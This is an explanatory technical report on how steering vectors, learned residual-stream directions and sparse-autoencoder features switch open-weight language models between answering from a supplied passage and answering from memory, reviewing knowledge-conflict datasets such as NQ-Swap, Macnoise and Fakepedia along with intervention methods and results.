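# Steering vectors and sparse-autoencoder features that switch a language model between context and memory

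## Answers from the prompt and answers from memory

A large language model can answer a factual question from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, the model has to go with one of them. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to control that choice by altering the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs. This requires access to the activations, so nearly all the experiments use open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. Most are Llama, Gemma or Mistral models with about seven to nine billion parameters, which is small compared with commercial systems.

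*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts such as a text stating that the capital of France is London, followed by a question asking for the capital of France. "London" is the *context answer*, which the supplied text supports, and "Paris" is the *memory answer*, which the model gives from its weights when the prompt supplies no text. Many papers call the memory answer the parametric answer. When the two answers differ, this is called a *knowledge conflict*. The term dates back to *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), which applied it to passages that contradict what a model learned in training.

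Which answer is better depends on the situation. A model's memory covers only its training data, so someone who supplies a newer document wants the model to follow it. If the document contains planted misinformation, following it does harm. Minder and colleagues also describe a case where one user wants both kinds of answer in a single conversation. The user pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, which the model should take from the article. The user then asks for criticisms of that argument, and the model should draw on memory if the article presents its conclusion as settled fact.

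*Contextual faithfulness* is agreement between the output and the supplied text, whether or not the text is true. Tests in this field differ on whether they reward it. *When to Trust Context* (2025) asks in which year a census put the population of the Iranian village of Lukhi at 35. The test passage gives a different year from the true answer, 2006, but 2006 still counts as correct. Longpre and colleagues alter passages similarly but count the altered answer as correct. A model that always copied from the passage would do well on their test but get the census question wrong.

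Models do not follow a simple rule without intervention either. In *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models*, Farahani and Johansson (2024) asked ATLAS, a model that looks up passages before it answers, for the capital of Sweden and varied one sentence of context. Small changes in wording changed the answer, sometimes not in a direction that a careful reader would endorse. The model answered "Milan" with probability 0.95 when told that Milan became the official capital of Sweden in 1634, but "Stockholm" with probability 0.51 when told only that Milan "has been the capital since 1634". It answered "Milan" with probability 0.98 when the sentence was about Milan becoming well known in Sweden and did not mention a capital.

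### Manufacturing a conflict

Real conflicts are hard to collect in bulk, so researchers create them. The most popular method is entity substitution, according to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), and researchers usually follow the procedure from Longpre and colleagues. They start with Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries paired with Wikipedia passages, and write each item as a triple $(q, a, c)$ of question, answer and passage. Software selects the items whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. In the standard version, it then replaces every occurrence of $a$ in the passage with $a'$, drawn at random from other answers of the same type, which gives $(q, a', c')$. Later papers call the resulting dataset NQ-Swap.

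One item asks whom the US fought in World War I. In the original passage, the United States declares war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The altered passage replaces Germany with Taiwan, so "Taiwan" is the context answer and "Germany" is the memory answer. Human graders judged 84% of such random swaps grammatical, compared with 98% of the original passages. They also marked the expected answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals, so even a reader who always answered from the passage would score below 100%.

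Swapping the answer in a passage can also leave details that no longer fit. In an example from *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the question is who created Victoria's Secret, and the original passage names Roy Raymond and his wife Gaye Raymond. After the swap, the founder is Patrick Denham, but his wife is still Gaye Raymond. Hong and colleagues checked a sample of swapped passages by hand and found such mismatches in 27.5% of them.

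Their alternative, Macnoise, has a language model rewrite the whole passage (GPT-4 for the evaluation items, GPT-3.5 for the training items). The new passage must still answer the question and stay near the original length, but no longer support the original answer. In the Macnoise version, John Thompson founds Victoria's Secret with his wife Gaye Thompson, and the anecdote about an embarrassed husband shopping for lingerie now includes John. The hand-checked sample contained no mismatches. Whether the rewrites mislead a model more than entity swaps do depends on the model. With clean passages, text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, answered 50.4% of a sample of questions correctly. With about 35% of the passages altered, its accuracy fell to 22.7% under entity swaps and 16.0% under Macnoise. The accuracy of FiD, a much smaller model fine-tuned to answer from retrieved passages, fell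 from 62.5% to about 28% under either method.

A Macnoise passage can even be more accurate than the one it replaces. In the dataset, the correct answer to when the Buffalo Bills last won their division is 1995. GPT-4's "counterfactual" passage changes this to the 2020 season, when the Bills did win the division. An edit that pushes a model back to its memory answer would count as a success on this item but give the user an outdated answer.

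Altering the passage creates a conflict only if the model would otherwise give the original answer from memory. A closed-book test checks this directly. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, ask the model the question without any passage, take the most likely token at each step, and treat the result as the memory answer. They include three *in-context demonstrations*, worked examples placed in the prompt, only to set the format of the answer. Farahani and Johansson are stricter and keep only the questions that their model answers correctly both with and without the passage.

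Longpre and colleagues use a weaker filter. They keep the questions that a model answers correctly when it has the original passage in front of it, and a model can pass that filter by copying. On these items they compute a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of outputs that match the original answer and $p_s$ the share that match the substitute.

This looseness affects how to interpret later results. In Hong and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-003 without any passages answered only 36.8% of their test questions from Natural Questions. Unless a test set is limited to questions the model can answer from memory, a low rate of memory answers can mean either that the model deferred to the passage or that it did not know the answer. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* points out that when a model cannot answer a question from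 memory, the altered passage may not contradict its knowledge.

Baseline rates come from Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*. They describe a closed-book check for the 128 questions per dataset set aside for demonstrations and tuning. For test questions, they define the memory answer as the one that the original passage supports. Without any edit, Llama-3-8B gave the context answer to 42.7% of NQ-Swap questions and the memory answer to 26.6%. On Macnoise the figures were 69.4% and 19.0%. Nearly a third of the NQ-Swap outputs matched neither answer exactly, so an edit could raise one rate without lowering the other. The 42.7% baseline is also unstable, with a deviation of 8.4 points across five sets of demonstrations, although none of those demonstrations contained a conflict.

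### The residual stream and the last prompt token

All these models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position, 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3-8B. Every layer changes that vector by addition. Its attention block brings in information from other positions, its feed-forward block (often "MLP") then works on each position separately, and the layer adds the output of both to what was already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update at position $i$ and layer $l$ is

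$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

with $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the feed-forward output. The running sum $h_i$ is the *residual stream*. Later papers credit this way of looking at a transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It suits anyone who wants to interfere with a model, because a vector added to the stream at one layer reaches every layer above it.

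Most edits for knowledge conflicts are made at the last token of the prompt. The model predicts each next token from the final-layer vector at the current last position, so the residual stream at the end of the prompt determines the first token of the answer. By the middle layers, attention has had several chances to carry information from the passage and the question to that position. Editing there also leaves the model's representation of the passage unchanged. For short answers such as "London" and "Paris", the first token mostly determines the whole answer. Long answers are harder because the model makes a new prediction at every token, and the effect of a single edit at the end of the prompt may not last.

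### Reading an activation and changing it

It is one thing to find information in an activation (any of these internal vectors) and another to show that the model's behaviour depends on it. The standard tool for finding it is a *linear probe*, a logistic regression that takes an activation $x$ and outputs a probability,

$$P(y = 1 \mid x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(xW),$$

where $W$ is a learned list of weights. In their residual-stream study, Zhao and colleagues trained such probes on Llama-3-8B to tell prompts with a conflicting passage from prompts with a supporting one. In the early layers the probes did no better than chance. Accuracy rose from around the 8th layer and peaked at about 90% near the 14th. A second set of probes predicted which of the two answers the model would go on to give, and their performance climbed until about the 16th layer. Zhao and colleagues suggest on this basis that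 the model registers a conflict first and picks a source afterwards.

However, the probes don't change the model, and a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's choice. The conflicting passages in this experiment came from NQ-Swap, where a founder's wife may have the wrong surname, so some of the 90% could reflect clumsy text rather than a clash with memory. Even a clean signal might be present in the residual stream without any later layer using it.

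Testing for cause means changing the activation and watching the output. In an *interchange intervention*, the experimenter runs the model on two contrasting prompts and replaces part of one run's activation with the same part from the other run. Farahani and Johansson use a version of this to measure how much a given component contributes to copying. They score each output by

$$Y = \log \frac{P(\text{altered answer} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{true answer} \mid \text{context})}.$$

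They first run the model on an altered passage (say, one that makes Rome the capital of Iran) and record one internal activation. Then they run it on the original passage with the recorded activation replacing the normal one. The change in $Y$ is that component's *indirect effect*. If the output shifts towards "Rome" even though the original passage contains "Tehran", the activation contributed to the copying.

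A successful edit shows that pushing the residual stream in some direction changes the answer, but the unedited model may choose between context and memory in some other way.

In 2023 and 2024, Yu, Ortu, Jin and their colleagues looked for individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) that promote either the answer from the prompt or the answer from memory. According to Minder and colleagues, Yu's and Ortu's groups gained only limited control in both directions, while Jin's group could steer the model by switching some heads off. The methods this report covers edit the residual stream, the sum to which all the heads add their outputs.

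### Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

The simplest such edit adds the same vector every time:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is a *steering vector* and $\alpha$ is the *steering strength*. To get $v$, researchers can either learn a single direction by optimisation or take the average activations from runs that ended in context answers and subtract the average from runs that ended in memory answers.

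A vector computed from averages is flawed because it contains everything that differed between the two groups of runs, which may include the topic, the length of the passage or the kind of entity asked about. In their steering paper, Zhao and colleagues also object that activations are dense (nearly every coordinate is in use on every input) and that each coordinate helps represent many unrelated things. A small change to one coordinate can therefore disturb the representation of several of these things.

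A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) offers another set of coordinates. It is a small separate network that researchers train on activations from a finished model. It encodes an activation $h$ of length $d$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i f_i.$$

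$W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a function that never outputs a negative number, such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Each $f_i$ is a learned direction in the residual stream. An *SAE feature* is one such direction together with the number $z_i$, which measures how active it is on the given input. The SAEs that Zhao and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B have $n = 131{,}072$ features for $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, or 32 features per dimension.

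Training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$ and keeps $z$ sparse, either by penalising active features or by keeping only the $k$ largest values. Zhao and colleagues used the second method when they trained their own SAEs for Llama-2-7B on 10 billion tokens of text, which took about 300 GPU-hours per layer. For Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, they used SAEs that others had released.

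The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Suppose that one feature is active when the model copies from a passage, and another when the subject is French geography. An editor could then weaken the copying feature and leave the geography alone. In general the edit becomes

$$h' = h + \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i f_i,$$

where $S$ is a small set of chosen features and $\delta_i$ the amount by which to raise or lower each one. Zhao and colleagues, who pick $S$ by how strongly a feature's activity goes with the choice of answer, used less than 0.05% of the SAE activations in the six layers of Gemma-2-9B that they edited.

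An SAE edit selects only a few features, but their sum is an ordinary dense vector, so adding it to the residual stream still changes most coordinates. The features also overlap, because 131,072 directions cannot all be at right angles in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Moving an activation along one of them therefore also moves it a little along others. Whether an SAE edit is narrower in practice depends on how well the learned features line up with the choice between context and memory.

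## A single learned direction that sets which source is used

Minder and colleagues learned a single direction in one layer's residual stream for each of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Setting the coordinate along this direction to one value makes the model answer from the passage, and setting it to another makes it answer from memory. In the published version (ICLR 2025), they take this as evidence of "a single fundamental subspace" behind the choice. Here, the subspace is one-dimensional, so it means the same as a direction. The experiments show considerable control over short answers, but they are weaker evidence about how an unedited model chooses, because training selected the direction for its effect on the output.

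### Identical prompts with opposite instructions

To find where a model represents a choice, it helps to compare two runs that differ only in that choice. Minder and colleagues therefore designed *controllable context sensitivity*, a task in which the question and passage stay the same and only an instruction changes. In the example about the capital of France, the correct answer is "London" if the instruction is to use only the context and "Paris" if the instruction is to ignore it.

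They score models by *pair accuracy*, which counts an item only if the model gets both versions right:

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{context answer when told to follow}\right]\cdot \mathbf{1}\left[\text{memory answer when told to ignore}\right].$$

A model that always copies from the passage gets half of the prompts right but has a pair accuracy of zero. A model that does not know the capital of France also fails the item, so its lack of knowledge is not mistaken for following the passage, as it can be on a loosely filtered version of NQ-Swap. However, you can't tell from pair accuracy which of the two answers was wrong.

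Most of the questions come from BaseFakepedia, which has 23 types of relation, such as a country's capital or the maker of a product. The underlying collection, Fakepedia, comes from *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023). Fakepedia was built from ParaRel, a dataset of facts that each have a subject, relation and object. Replacing the objects produced 21,308 false facts, and a language model then wrote a paragraph implying each one.

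These paragraphs are more fluent than the entity swaps in NQ-Swap, but they can hint at the memory answer. One describes Pasi Rautiainen as a "Finnish-born artist and activist" who moved to Tunisia and became an honorary citizen there. The prompt then asks the model to complete "Pasi Rautiainen is a citizen of". A model told to ignore the context could still get a hint from "Finnish-born". Another paragraph makes Tehran the capital of Madagascar but mentions the city's Persian influences.

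Two other test sets are harder. In MultihopFakepedia, the passage implies the false answer through an extra step. For example, it says that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the question is which country Tunis is in. The Arithmetic set redefines part of a sum. If the context says that 5 = 9 and the question is (5 + 1)/2, the memory answer is 3 and the context answer is 5.

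Before looking inside the models, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned them to do the task well. They started from the instruct versions, which developers had already trained to follow chat instructions, and used 2,048 BaseFakepedia examples. Their method was QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices, in this case only in the attention blocks. The fine-tuned models reached pair accuracies of 85% to 95% on BaseFakepedia. Llama with ten demonstrations in its prompt and no fine-tuning reached about 88%, but its accuracy fell much more than the fine-tuned version's on MultihopFakepedia. Both versions did far worse on Arithmetic.

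They also tried replacing the worded instruction with a line such as "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1". Llama models trained on the numerical version also did well with the worded one, but those trained on the worded version did not do well with the numerical one. They searched for a direction in the model fine-tuned on worded instructions.

### Finding the layers that carry the instruction

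To solve this task, a model has to retrieve an answer from memory, retrieve an answer from the passage and choose between them. Minder and colleagues used interchange interventions at the last token of the prompt to look for the layers involved in each step. They replaced only the outputs of the attention blocks, which bring in information from the passage and the instruction.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so testing every set of layers would take about four billion tests. The study instead used a search whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of layers. The search relies on the Token Identity Patchscope, which uses the model itself to translate an intermediate residual-stream vector into token probabilities. These probabilities show how strongly "Paris" or "London" is present at each layer, before the model produces any output.

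Suppose that the source run contains the instruction to ignore the context and ends in "Paris", while the target run contains the instruction to follow it and ends in "London". The search then goes as follows:

1. Copy attention outputs from the source run into the target run, starting at the bottom layer and adding one layer at a time, until "Paris" reaches a probability of 0.88 at some layer.
2. Remove layers from the bottom of this range for as long as "Paris" stays above that threshold. The layers that remain are the *base range*.
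3. If "Paris" still does not beat "London" by a margin of 0.3 at the output, find later layers where the probability of "Paris" changes sharply and copy those attention outputs too.

In the fine-tuned Llama model, copying layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The evidence suggests that these layers bring in only the instruction, rather than the answer itself, and that later layers fetch the matching answer. When the intervention switched the model towards the context answer, the probability of that answer stayed low until after layer 24. The result also fits with Zhao and colleagues' probes on the closely related Llama-3-8B.

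A second set of interventions kept the instruction the same and varied the answer. For memory answers, the source prompt asked for the capital of France, the target prompt asked for the capital of Italy, and both included an instruction to ignore the context. Copying the base range made "Paris" likely between layers 17 and 23, but later processing suppressed it. Copying layer 24 as well restored it. Transferring the context answer also required layer 24. Minder and colleagues suggest that this layer loads one answer or the other depending on the instruction that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream.

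They ran the memory-answer test on the feed-forward blocks too, because earlier research locates stored facts there. Copying the feed-forward outputs of every layer at the last token raised the average probability of the source answer to no more than 54%. Copying the attention outputs of just seven layers raised it to 86%. They attribute this to feed-forward blocks retrieving the fact at earlier positions and attention then carrying it to the end of the prompt.

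The exact layer numbers are somewhat uncertain. More than one set of layers can produce the same switch. For instance, the context answer also transferred when only layers after the 23rd changed. An earlier version of the work, in which the researchers chose some of the layers by hand, gave slightly different numbers. By the end of layer 16, the residual stream at the last token seems to contain the instruction but not yet the answer, which is what matters for the next step.

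### Learning the direction

Copying the attention outputs of five layers replaces about 20,000 numbers. Minder and colleagues asked whether replacing a single number would be enough. They looked for a unit vector $u$ (a vector of length 1) in the residual stream after layer 16, such that the activation's coordinate along $u$ records which source to follow.

Any activation $h$ splits into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

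$$h = (I - uu^\top)h + uu^\top h.$$

The matrix $uu^\top$ is a *rank-1 projection*, so it keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the line spanned by $u$. The number $u^\top h$ is the coordinate of $h$ on that line.

Training uses the paired prompts. For each pair, the model runs on the source prompt, giving the activation $h_s$, and on the target prompt, giving $h_t$. The target run then continues with its own activation, except that its coordinate along $u$ comes from the source run:

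$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - uu^\top)h_t + uu^\top h_s = h_t + (u^\top h_s - u^\top h_t)\,u.$$

If $u$ really captures the instruction, this swap should make the target run produce the source run's answer. The training loss is therefore

$$J(u) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \tilde{p}\,(a_{s_n} \mid t_n),$$

where $t_n$ is the target prompt, $a_{s_n}$ is the source run's answer and $\tilde{p}$ is the probability that the model assigns to it after the swap. For a target prompt that says to ignore the context, the loss falls as "London" becomes more likely. For a target prompt that says to follow the context, it falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The model's weights stay frozen, and gradient descent adjusts only $u$. The training pairs were BaseFakepedia items on which the fine-tuned model had given both correct answers.

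This approach builds on distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues for finding directions that correspond to a variable in a proposed account of the model. Unlike the averaged vectors in the next section, $u$ is optimised based on the answer. The advantage is that capturing differences between the two runs that don't affect the answer does not by itself improve the training objective.

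### Setting the coordinate to a fixed value

Swapping needs a second run with the opposite instruction, which would be inconvenient in practice. Once $u$ is known, the edit can use a constant instead:

$$h' = (I - uu^\top)h + c\,u.$$

Minder and colleagues compared values of $c$ on a validation set and, for Llama-3.1-8B, chose $c = +6$ for answers from context and $c = -6$ for answers from memory.

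A two-dimensional example shows what the rule does. Let $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 0)$. The coordinate of $h$ along $u$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$, so the part of $h$ along $u$ is $3u = (1.8, 2.4)$. Removing it leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$. To request a memory answer, the edit adds $-6u = (-3.6, -4.8)$, and the result is

$$h' = (3.2, -2.4) + (-3.6, -4.8) = (-0.4, -7.2).$$

The new coordinate along $u$ is $0.6 \times (-0.4) + 0.8 \times (-7.2) = -6$, as intended, and the part at right angles to $u$ has not changed. With $c = +6$, the result would be $(6.8, 2.4)$.

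This differs from adding a steering vector of fixed strength. Adding $-6u$ to the same activation would move its coordinate from 3 to $-3$. If another prompt started with a coordinate of 8, the same addition would move it only to 2, which might not be low enough to change the answer. The setting rule moves both coordinates to $-6$ by adding $u$ with a strength of $c - u^\top h$, which depends on the input. However, it also erases whatever information the activation held along $u$, including any difference between a case where the model leaned heavily towards the passage and one where it was close to evenly split.

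The sign of $c$ is arbitrary, because $u$ and $-u$ define the same line. For Mistral, the values were $-5$ for context and $+5$ for memory. For Gemma-2, they were $+150$ for context and $-100$ for memory, so the scale differs greatly between models and the midpoint need not be zero. Anyone using this method on a new model has to learn a new $u$ and tune both values. Minder and colleagues call the coordinate a knob, but their steering tests use two values per model, so they don't show what intermediate values do.

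### Results with the instruction removed

The main test removes the instruction from the prompt and sets the coordinate instead. The prompt contains only the passage, the question and a request for a one-word answer, so the edit has to determine which source the model uses. On the fine-tuned Llama model, pair accuracy (the share of items where the model got both answers right) was 83%, compared with 95% with the instruction and no edit. Setting one coordinate in one layer therefore recovered most of the instruction's effect.

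The result for the ordinary instruct model is more informative, because that model had no training on this task. With the same $u$ and the same two values, its pair accuracy was 73%, well above its accuracy when the prompt specified which source to use. The model evidently had access to both the passage and the fact, but the short instruction did not make it choose between them reliably. A more carefully worded prompt might close some of that gap.

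With ten demonstrations in the prompt, steering the base model, which is trained only to predict text, produced higher pair accuracy than the explicit instruction did, and higher than steering the fine-tuned instruct model. Without demonstrations, the base model's pair accuracy was 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to its lack of training in following instructions. The direction can only switch the model between two answers if the model is going to give an answer, and a base model given only a question may continue the text in some other way.

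The fine-tuned base model is the hardest failure to explain, because the edit had relatively little effect even though the model had been trained on the task. Minder and colleagues suggest that its weights had moved furthest from those of the fine-tuned instruct model, where they learned $u$. Alternatively, this model may have learned to represent the choice along a different direction. Learning a new $u$ from the fine-tuned base model itself and comparing the two vectors would help distinguish these explanations. If the vectors were very different, it would be hard to argue that every way of learning the task uses the same direction.

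They also measured the coordinate in unedited models. For each version of Llama, they compared its average value on prompts with an instruction to follow the context and on prompts with an instruction to ignore it. Versions with a larger gap between the two averages tended to do better on the task (correlation 0.908). The correlations for Gemma-2 and Mistral were above 0.87. These measurements come from ordinary runs, so they can't be an artefact of pushing the coordinate to an unusual value. But each data point is a model version, and each family has only a handful of versions. Fine-tuning and demonstrations could also increase the gap and improve performance without one causing the other.

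### Other models and harder questions

Repeating the whole procedure on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 produced a working direction in each. In both families, the direction from the fine-tuned instruct model also worked on the instruct model without that fine-tuning and on the base model. Pair accuracies with the direction were generally similar to or higher than those with explicit instructions.

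The Llama direction, learned only from BaseFakepedia, also worked on MultihopFakepedia and Arithmetic, where steering again did about as well as the explicit instruction or better. That is easier to achieve on Arithmetic, because even the fine-tuned model given the instruction did much worse there than on BaseFakepedia.

Part of the difficulty is that the models are better at copying an answer from the context than at reasoning with the information in it. For the question (5 + 1)/2, one context might include the claim that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, so the model only has to repeat the 7. Another might include the claim that 5 + 1 = 8, so the model has to divide 8 by 2 to get 4. Minder and colleagues report that both fine-tuning and steering generally work better in the first case. Many practical uses resemble the second. For example, if a document gives a new tax rate and the user asks how much tax they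 owe, the model has to calculate the answer from that rate.

An independent test suggests that control is also weaker on other datasets. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the method on NQ-Swap and Macnoise as a baseline for their own method. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a passage, and measured how often the output contained the requested answer and not the other one. The table gives these rates, in per cent, before and after the edit.

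| Model | NQ-Swap, memory answer | NQ-Swap, context answer | Macnoise, memory answer | Macnoise, context answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 33.7 → 53.5 | 49.4 → 52.3 | 46.1 → 55.2 | 27.3 → 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 → 50.8 | 36.7 → 46.1 | 50.8 → 53.1 | 22.2 → 27.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 32.8 → 58.6 | 52.6 → 60.7 | 45.5 → 59.4 | 25.4 → 32.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 42.2 → 52.1 | 45.8 → 54.6 | 50.3 → 56.8 | 23.8 → 28.6 |

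Every rate moved in the intended direction, but the gains ranged from 2.3 to 25.8 points. Pair accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two success rates, so Llama's is at most 52.3% on NQ-Swap and 30.1% on Macnoise, compared with the 73% it reached on BaseFakepedia.

The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Lou and colleagues let the model write up to 200 tokens instead of one word, and they count an output that mentions both answers as a failure, whether the model is being steered toward context or memory. They also had less reason to tune a rival method than their own. I don't expect these differences to explain the whole gap, though, and the results are a reason not to treat the BaseFakepedia figures as typical.

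### Is the direction "fundamental"?

Minder and colleagues claim that the direction is basic to a model, so that fine-tuning and demonstrations both work by setting its value. They also claim that other language models have a similar direction.

Transfer within the Llama family supports part of the first claim. The untuned instruct model responds to the same coordinate, so fine-tuning on the task cannot have created the whole pathway. The untuned model's layers above the 16th must already be able to switch sources in response to a change along $u$.

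However, these models are closely related. The instruct model was trained from the base model, and the fine-tuning used 2,048 examples and adjusted only the attention blocks. If $u$ depends on a quirk of the fine-tuned model's weights, the untuned model probably shares that quirk. Gemma-2 and Mistral are more independent, but each has its own $u$ in its own space, not one transferred from Llama. The results therefore show that the same search succeeds in three model families, which is a weaker finding than a shared mechanism.

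The deeper problem is that the search selects a direction by its effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a direction can have such an effect without being one the model uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is $+4$ when the instruction is to follow the context and $-4$ when it is to ignore it, but no later layer uses this coordinate. The second is 0 in both cases, but a large value would make later layers produce the context answer. Swapping either coordinate alone between the two runs doesn't change the output, because the first has no effect and the second is the same in both runs.

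Now take the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and copy its coordinate from the "follow" run, $(4, 0)$, into the "ignore" run, $(-4, 0)$. The result is

$$(-4, 0) + \frac{8}{\sqrt{2}}\,u = (0, 4).$$

The second coordinate rises from 0 to 4, a value it takes in neither original run, and the answer flips. The diagonal combines a signal that the model does not use with a pathway that is normally inactive. Gradient descent on a loss like $J(u)$ could converge to it.

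Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in real models, on a task of choosing the name that completes a sentence and on factual recall. These directions were in the hidden activations of feed-forward blocks, where many directions have no effect because the block's final matrix discards them. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion, and on the name task they found a direction there that further experiments confirmed was part of the model's normal computation. Minder and colleagues worked in the residual stream, so by this argument their direction is less likely to be illusory.

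The correlation of 0.908 is weaker evidence than it might seem. In the example, the coordinate along the diagonal also differs between the two unedited runs, because of the half that has no effect. A model that represents the instruction more clearly could show a wider gap along such a direction and also do better on the task, even if it passed the choice along by another route. The illusion is detectable in the example because swapping only the coordinate that later layers read has no effect. That check is harder to carry out in the residual stream, where each higher layer reads the activation differently.

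It is also unclear what $u$ represents, even if the model does use it. The paired prompts differ only in their instructions, so the direction could partly reflect something broader than the choice of source, such as how the model handles an instruction to disregard part of its prompt. Minder and colleagues leave to future work whether the direction affects instruction-following in general. Lou and colleagues, who steer along a different single direction, call theirs "a useful control axis rather than a complete mechanism", a description that also suits $u$. They note that attention heads, feed-forward features and decoding may all play a part.

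One number may not be enough to describe how a model combines its sources. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, point out that the task covers only conflicts between the passage and memory. The two can also agree, each can supply part of the answer, or the passage can be irrelevant. A single coordinate can represent the balance between the sources, but it cannot distinguish heavy use of both from light use of both. When the researchers projected answer tokens onto a single direction in the same three model families, the values for these kinds of case overlapped and their averages were close to zero.

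They propose two directions at right angles, $u_c$ for context and $u_p$ for memory, with a separate value for each:

$$h' = (I - P)h + c\,u_c + p\,u_p,$$

where $P$ projects onto the plane that the two directions span. Across four datasets and three models, the edited model gave the same answer as it did under an explicit instruction in 83% to 96% of cases. Islam and colleagues compared these edits with instructions and not with a one-direction edit, so the figures do not show that a second direction gives better control over conflicts. Nor does the overlap undermine the results on BaseFakepedia, where the model has to pick one of two answers and a single number is enough to say which.

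The single direction can't be used for every task, because it switches between context and memory and has no setting for using both. A user who asks for criticisms of a newspaper article, for example, needs the model to use both the article and its memory in the same answer.

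## Steering vectors made from averaged activations

Minder and colleagues had to train their direction. A simpler method only needs the model to read some prompts. It runs the model on two contrasting sets, averages the activations of each set at one layer and takes the difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n^{+} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n^{-}.$$

For knowledge conflicts, $h^{+}$ might come from prompts that contain a passage and $h^{-}$ from the same questions without one. The edit adds $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at that layer while the model generates its answer. With these prompts, a positive steering strength $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the passage and a negative one pushes it towards memory. The method is usually called difference-in-means steering or contrastive activation addition. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation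 Steering* (2025) credits it to Turner, Panickssery and their colleagues.

### Adding a vector versus setting a coordinate

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. The first tracks how much the model relies on the passage, and the model gives the context answer whenever this coordinate is above 0. The second tracks the length of the prompt. Two prompts with passages have activations (4, 7) and (2, 5), which average (3, 6). The same two questions without passages have activations (−1, 2) and (−3, 0), which average (−2, 1). The steering vector is the difference, (5, 5), so adding it changes the length coordinate as much as the reliance coordinate.

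Now take three new prompts for which the model would give the memory answer:

| Original activation | After adding $v$ | After adding $2v$ | After setting the first coordinate to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 6) | (4, 11) | (9, 16) | (3, 6) |
| (−4, 6) | (1, 11) | (6, 16) | (3, 6) |
| (−7, 6) | (−2, 11) | (3, 16) | (3, 6) |

Adding $v$ moves every prompt by the same amount, so the third prompt, which started furthest from 0, still produces the memory answer. Doubling the strength switches the third prompt too, but raises the second coordinate to 16, and no prompt in the example started above 7. Later layers then receive an activation unlike those that ordinary text produces, which may be why strong steering can garble the output. Setting the first coordinate avoids both problems here, but the researcher must already know which direction to set.

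One remedy is to remove unwanted components from the vector before using it. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which studies conflicts in code generation, subtracts the average activation for ordinary prompts from the average for conflicting ones, then keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the weight vector of a linear probe. If the probe in the example used only the first coordinate, this would turn (5, 5) into (5, 0).

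### How ContextFocus builds its vector

In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) use averaged activations to make models follow the supplied text. They take 1,501 questions from NQ-Swap and write two prompts for each. The positive prompt contains the question, an altered passage and an instruction to answer from the context. The negative prompt contains only the question. For instance, one question asks who played Mike Stivic in the television series *All in the Family*, and the altered passage names Mirai Nagasu. The instruction comes in 20 different wordings, so that the average depends less on any one of them.

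The activations come from the last token of each prompt. To choose a layer, Anand and colleagues add the vector, multiplied by two, at each layer in turn and count the answers that come from the context on 200 other NQ-Swap questions. The best layers were the 13th for Llama-3.1-8B, the 11th for Mistral-7B-v0.3 and the 32nd for Llama-3.1-70B, all instruct models.

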